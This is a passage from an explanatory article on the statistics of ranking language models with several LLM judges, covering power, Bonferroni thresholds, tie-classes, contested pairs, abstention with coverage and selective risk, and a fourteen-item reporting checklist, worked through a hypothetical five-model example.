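This requirement lowers power. If a trial has an 80% chance of success on each of two independent measures, its chance of succeeding on both is only 64%. The FDA suggests a larger trial, with about 90% power on each measure. Three independent judges would need about 93% each to keep the overall chance at about 80%. With nine independent judges at 80% each, a real difference would pass all nine tests only 13% of the time. The FDA advises careful thought before requiring success on more than two measures, and a publisher should be similarly cautious about large panels. In practice the loss of power is usually smaller, because judges who see the same answers tend to err in the same direction.

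*Comment on “Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials”* (Niehaus, Viviano and Wüthrich, 2022) points out that the combined test can be far stricter than intended. If two independent judges are both indifferent and each judge's test has a 2.5% false-alarm rate, the chance that both wrongly favour A is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 0.06%. If the publisher raised each judge's false-alarm rate to 15.8%, the combined rate would be 2.5% and real differences would be much easier to detect.

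The looser test works only if the judges are all indifferent or all have a preference. If one judge strongly prefers A and the other is indifferent, it produces a false claim about 15.8% of the time. The FDA rejects even a small increase in the rate of false claims, to 6% or 7%. Niehaus and colleagues accept the ordinary threshold when the goal is to establish an effect on every measure, but they argue that the test should depend on the decision it informs. A publisher who cares only about the panel's average can test that instead. If three judges put A ahead by 9, 8 and 5 points and the threshold is 6.3, the strict rule leaves the pair unresolved, but the average lead of 7.3 points passes. The publisher should choose between these two claims before seeing the scores.

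### Five models and three judges

In this hypothetical example, three judges compare five models, P to T, against a fixed baseline on 500 business-writing prompts. The table shows each model's win rate in percent.

| | P | Q | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 70 | 67 | 58 | 56 | 40 |
| Judge 2 | 68 | 71 | 59 | 55 | 42 |
| Judge 3 | 69 | 68 | 54 | 57 | 38 |
| Average | 69.0 | 68.7 | 57.0 | 56.0 | 40.0 |

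By average, the models rank P, Q, R, S, T. To see how much of this order the data support, suppose the paired differences have an SD of 50 points. Each gap then has a standard error of 50 / √500, or 2.24 points. Five models make ten pairs, so with a Bonferroni correction a gap has to exceed 2.81 standard errors, or 6.3 points, to be statistically significant. A single judge has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 8.2 points.

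| Pair | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P − Q | +3 | −3 | +1 | Unresolved |
| P − R | +12 | +9 | +15 | Resolved |
| P − S | +14 | +13 | +12 | Resolved |
| Q − R | +9 | +12 | +14 | Resolved |
| Q − S | +11 | +16 | +11 | Resolved |
| R − S | +2 | +4 | −3 | Unresolved |
| Each of the four − T | +16 or more | +13 or more | +16 or more | Resolved |

Eight of the ten pairs are resolved. Both P and Q are above both R and S, and all four are above T, so the tie-classes are {P, Q}, {R, S} and {T}. The publisher could write:

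> On English business-writing requests like our 500 prompts, judges 1, 2 and 3 each prefer P and Q to R and S, and prefer all four to T. We give no order between P and Q or between R and S because our data did not settle these pairs. This does not show that the models in either pair are equal. With one judge, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 8.2 points. There is at most a 5% chance that any of the eight orderings we report is false. We chose the judges, the test and the rule for withholding an order before seeing any verdicts.

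If the three judges' errors were independent, a gap would have to be about 9.5 points to have an 80% chance of being detected by all three. To have the same chance of detecting a gap of 8.2 points, the publisher would need about 685 prompts instead of 500.

Even a much longer test might not put P and Q in order. With about 3,700 prompts, each judge would have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point gap. But if judge 1 really prefers P by 3 points and judge 2 really prefers Q by 3 points, the pair would probably become contested.

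### When one judge disagrees

Suppose judge 3 gives R a score of 75 instead of 54, and nothing else changes. Judges 1 and 2 still score Q above R, by 9 and 12 points, but judge 3 now scores R above Q by 7. All three gaps exceed 6.3 points, so the pair is contested. Judge 3 also scores R above P, but only by 6 points, so that pair is unresolved.

R's average rises to 64, but the order of the averages is still P, Q, R, S, T. A reader who saw only the averages would not know that one judge had put R first.

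The publisher should now give each judge's results separately. Judges 1 and 2 each support the original three classes. Judge 3 puts P, Q and R above S, puts S above T, and prefers R to Q. Six pairs are still resolved under all three judges, so the publisher could write:

> Judges 1 and 2 prefer Q to R, but judge 3 prefers R, so we report each judge's results separately. All three prefer P and Q to S, and prefer the other four models to T.

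Unlike a resolved label, a contested label needs a correction for the number of judges. It requires only one judge on each side, so each additional judge increases the chance of a false one. With three judges and ten pairs, raising the threshold from 6.3 to 6.6 points keeps the chance of any false contested label below 5%. Judge 3's 7-point preference for R also exceeds the higher threshold. A false contested label is less serious than a false order, because the publisher would have withheld the order of an unresolved pair anyway.

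Dropping judge 3 would restore the original result, but the publisher shouldn't do so just because that judge disagrees with the others. Judge 3 may share a model family with R, or it may have detected errors that the other two missed. Human labels can help. Judges 1 and 3 are 16 points apart on this pair, so if their measured gaps are about right, at least one of them is 8 or more points from what people would say. If the difference between a judge's verdicts and people's has an SD of 48 points across prompts, as in the earlier example, about 280 labelled prompts would usually reveal an 8-point bias.

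### Coverage and error

Withholding the order of a pair is a form of abstention, which researchers have studied mostly in systems that classify things. Ferrara, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Bounded-Abstention Pairwise Learning to Rank*, extend the theory to rankings. They start with a ranker that can order any two items and add a rule, *g*, that equals 1 if the system gives its answer for a pair and 0 if it abstains. Two quantities describe the result:

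$$\text{coverage} = E[g], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\text{loss} \times g]}{E[g]}$$

Coverage is the share of pairs that the system orders. If each wrong order counts as a loss of 1, selective risk is the error rate among the ordered pairs. Ferrara and colleagues prove that, for any required coverage, the best rule is to order the pairs with the lowest chance of error and abstain on the rest.

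Suppose four pairs have a 1%, 5%, 20% and 40% chance of being ordered wrongly. Ordering all four gives an average error rate of 16.5%. Leaving out the worst pair lowers it to 8.7%, and leaving out the worst two lowers it to 3%.

In practice the system has to estimate these chances, and the benefit depends on how good the estimates are. On four datasets of search results, Ferrara and colleagues lowered the coverage from 99% to 70%. Accuracy on the remaining pairs rose when the system abstained where its confidence was lowest, and stayed flat when it abstained at random. Entropy, another common measure of uncertainty, did worse than random when they calculated it from Bradley-Terry probabilities. A publisher can make a similar mistake by relying on one judge's p-values, which don't account for that judge's bias, so a pair can look safe to publish when its order is wrong.

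Ferrara and colleagues fix the coverage in advance and minimise the error, which suits a company that can pay experts to review, say, 10% of its cases. A publisher of rankings should instead fix the error it will accept and maximise coverage, because with a coverage target it might have to publish orders that the data don't support.

In the five-model example, the first eight of the ten pairwise claims are almost certain. Going from 80% to 90% coverage adds "R above S". Based on the panel's average, and assuming that nothing else favours either model, that claim has a 22% to 33% chance of being wrong, depending on how strongly the judges' errors are correlated. Going to 100% adds "P above Q", which has a 40% to 44% chance of being wrong. The full order is therefore less than 50% likely to be correct.

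Low coverage doesn't guarantee accuracy. In Han and Kim's study, requiring a good judge to agree with a poor one cut coverage to 35% and slightly lowered precision.

### Objections to withholding an order

A buyer has to choose a model even if the publisher doesn't name a best one, and the model with the higher average is still the best guess. Lindley (1998), in *Decision analysis and bioequivalence trials*, makes a similar argument about trials that test whether two versions of a drug act alike in the body. He treats the question as a decision, not purely as inference, and gets a result that differs seriously from those of the usual significance tests.

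This holds for a buyer who can get P and Q at the same price. But P's estimated lead is only 0.3 points, so even a small discount on Q could reverse the choice. The publisher doesn't know each buyer's prices or needs, so it can serve buyers better by publishing the estimated gaps with their uncertainty than by declaring a winner. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* recommends using a ranking only to choose which systems to examine, and then testing those on representative tasks. Knowing that P and Q are both above the others is enough to draw up that shortlist.

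Many readers will also sort the table themselves. A publisher can't prevent this without hiding the scores, which would be worse, but the publisher can list the models alphabetically within each class and show a separate column for each judge. In the original five-model table, sorting by judge 1 gives P, Q, R, S, T. Sorting by judge 2 puts Q first, and sorting by judge 3 puts S above R. Readers who sort by more than one column will see which parts of the order depend on the judge.

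The most serious objection to withholding an ordering is that it can hide a bad result. A company whose model has lost could run a test too short to settle the order and report it as unresolved. It could also add a judge that hardly distinguishes the models. If a fourth judge gave all five models between 50 and 54 points, no pair would pass under every judge, and T's deficit of more than 25 points against P and Q would disappear from the published result.

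*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (Lyu and Thompson, 2026) tested 33 judge configurations against workers' ratings of AI responses to tasks from the workers' own occupations. One judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave nearly every response the same score. When a worker had rated one response above another, Llama gave the two different scores only 5.1% of the time. It agreed with the worker on 63.1% of the pairs it did order, but with ties counted as half right, its accuracy was 50.7%, about the same as guessing.

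Screening judges on labelled prompts and publishing each judge's results along with the overall coverage is better protection than fixing the panel in advance, which doesn't help if the publisher already knows that one judge is uninformative. Readers could then see that three judges had resolved eight pairs and the fourth none. The publisher should also commit to releasing the results whatever they are, since labelling rules can't help if the evaluation stays private.

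Tie-classes can mislead much as ranks do. In the example, a gap of 6.4 points passes the test and a gap of 6.2 fails, although the evidence is almost identical. The procedure never puts a boundary between two unresolved models, as some tiering rules do, but the boundaries may still change if the evaluation is repeated. If the true gaps equal the measured ones and the judges' errors are independent, a repeat of the five-model test would produce the same three classes only about three times in four. Most of the other repeats would merge {P, Q} with {R, S}, because one of the 9-point gaps would fall below the threshold. A reversal across a boundary would be extremely unlikely. The classes can therefore support "P is above R", but a model's class number means little by itself.

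### A reporting checklist

Ayyagari ends with eight recommendations for rankings by language-model judges, and Lyu and Thompson propose a six-item standard for evaluations that combine judges' scores. Ayyagari focuses mostly on whether the order is stable. Lyu and Thompson show that a judge can get the order right and the scores badly wrong. If a worker rates five responses 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and a judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, both put the responses in the same order, but with a pass mark of 7 the worker accepts three and the judge accepts none. In their data, workers found 61.1% of responses acceptable, while the judges' figures ranged from 3.0% to 97.9%.

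The first twelve items below come from these two sources. The last two add what the withholding procedure requires.

1. State what the results are for, such as comparing systems or estimating how many answers are acceptable, before choosing a judge.
2. Give each judge's version, temperature and reasoning budget. Ayyagari's Gemini judge ran with the smallest reasoning budget allowed, which may have affected its stability.
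3. Run each judge at least five times with caching turned off, and publish the scores from every run. Five is a minimum: a candidate that loses a prompt in all five runs could still have a true chance of winning it of up to about 45%.
4. Report how many verdicts ever changed between runs, how often those verdicts changed, and the number of runs.
5. Use at least two judges from different model families, or limit the claim to the named judge and warn that another might disagree.
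6. Vary the order in which judges see the answers, and report how much it matters.
7. Report how often each judge expresses a preference, and its accuracy both with and without ties.
8. Use a paired test to decide which models are tied. Checking whether each model's interval includes a 50% win rate against the baseline is not a substitute. Models with win rates of 80% and 78% would both clearly beat the baseline, but the data may not separate them from each other.
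9. When presenting a new model, give the probability that it outscores the specific rival named in the claim.
10. If the scores themselves matter, compare their average, their spread and the share above several pass marks with human ratings.
11. Compare the judge with a simple baseline. In Lyu and Thompson's study, a model based only on the words in each response ordered 64.3% of pairs correctly, against 65.8% for the best judge.
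12. Allow for related prompts and unreliable human labels when calculating uncertainty. If the publisher chose the judge or its settings by looking at the results, confirm the main comparison on new data.
13. Publish the rule for withholding an order and the date on which the publisher fixed it.
14. Label every pair as resolved, unresolved or contested, and give the coverage.

The third item is the most expensive, because five runs cost five times as much as one. Ayyagari considers this negligible next to the cost of training a model, but concedes that it burdens small projects where judging is the main expense. Because the choice of prompts caused most of the uncertainty in Ayyagari's rankings, new prompts are often a better use of the same budget. Five runs on 500 prompts take as many judge calls as one run on 2,500 prompts, and the longer test would lower the five-model example's threshold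 from 6.3 points to 2.8. A publisher who can write more prompts and pay for the candidates' extra answers could rerun the judge on a few hundred prompts to measure its stability, and spend the rest of the budget on new prompts.
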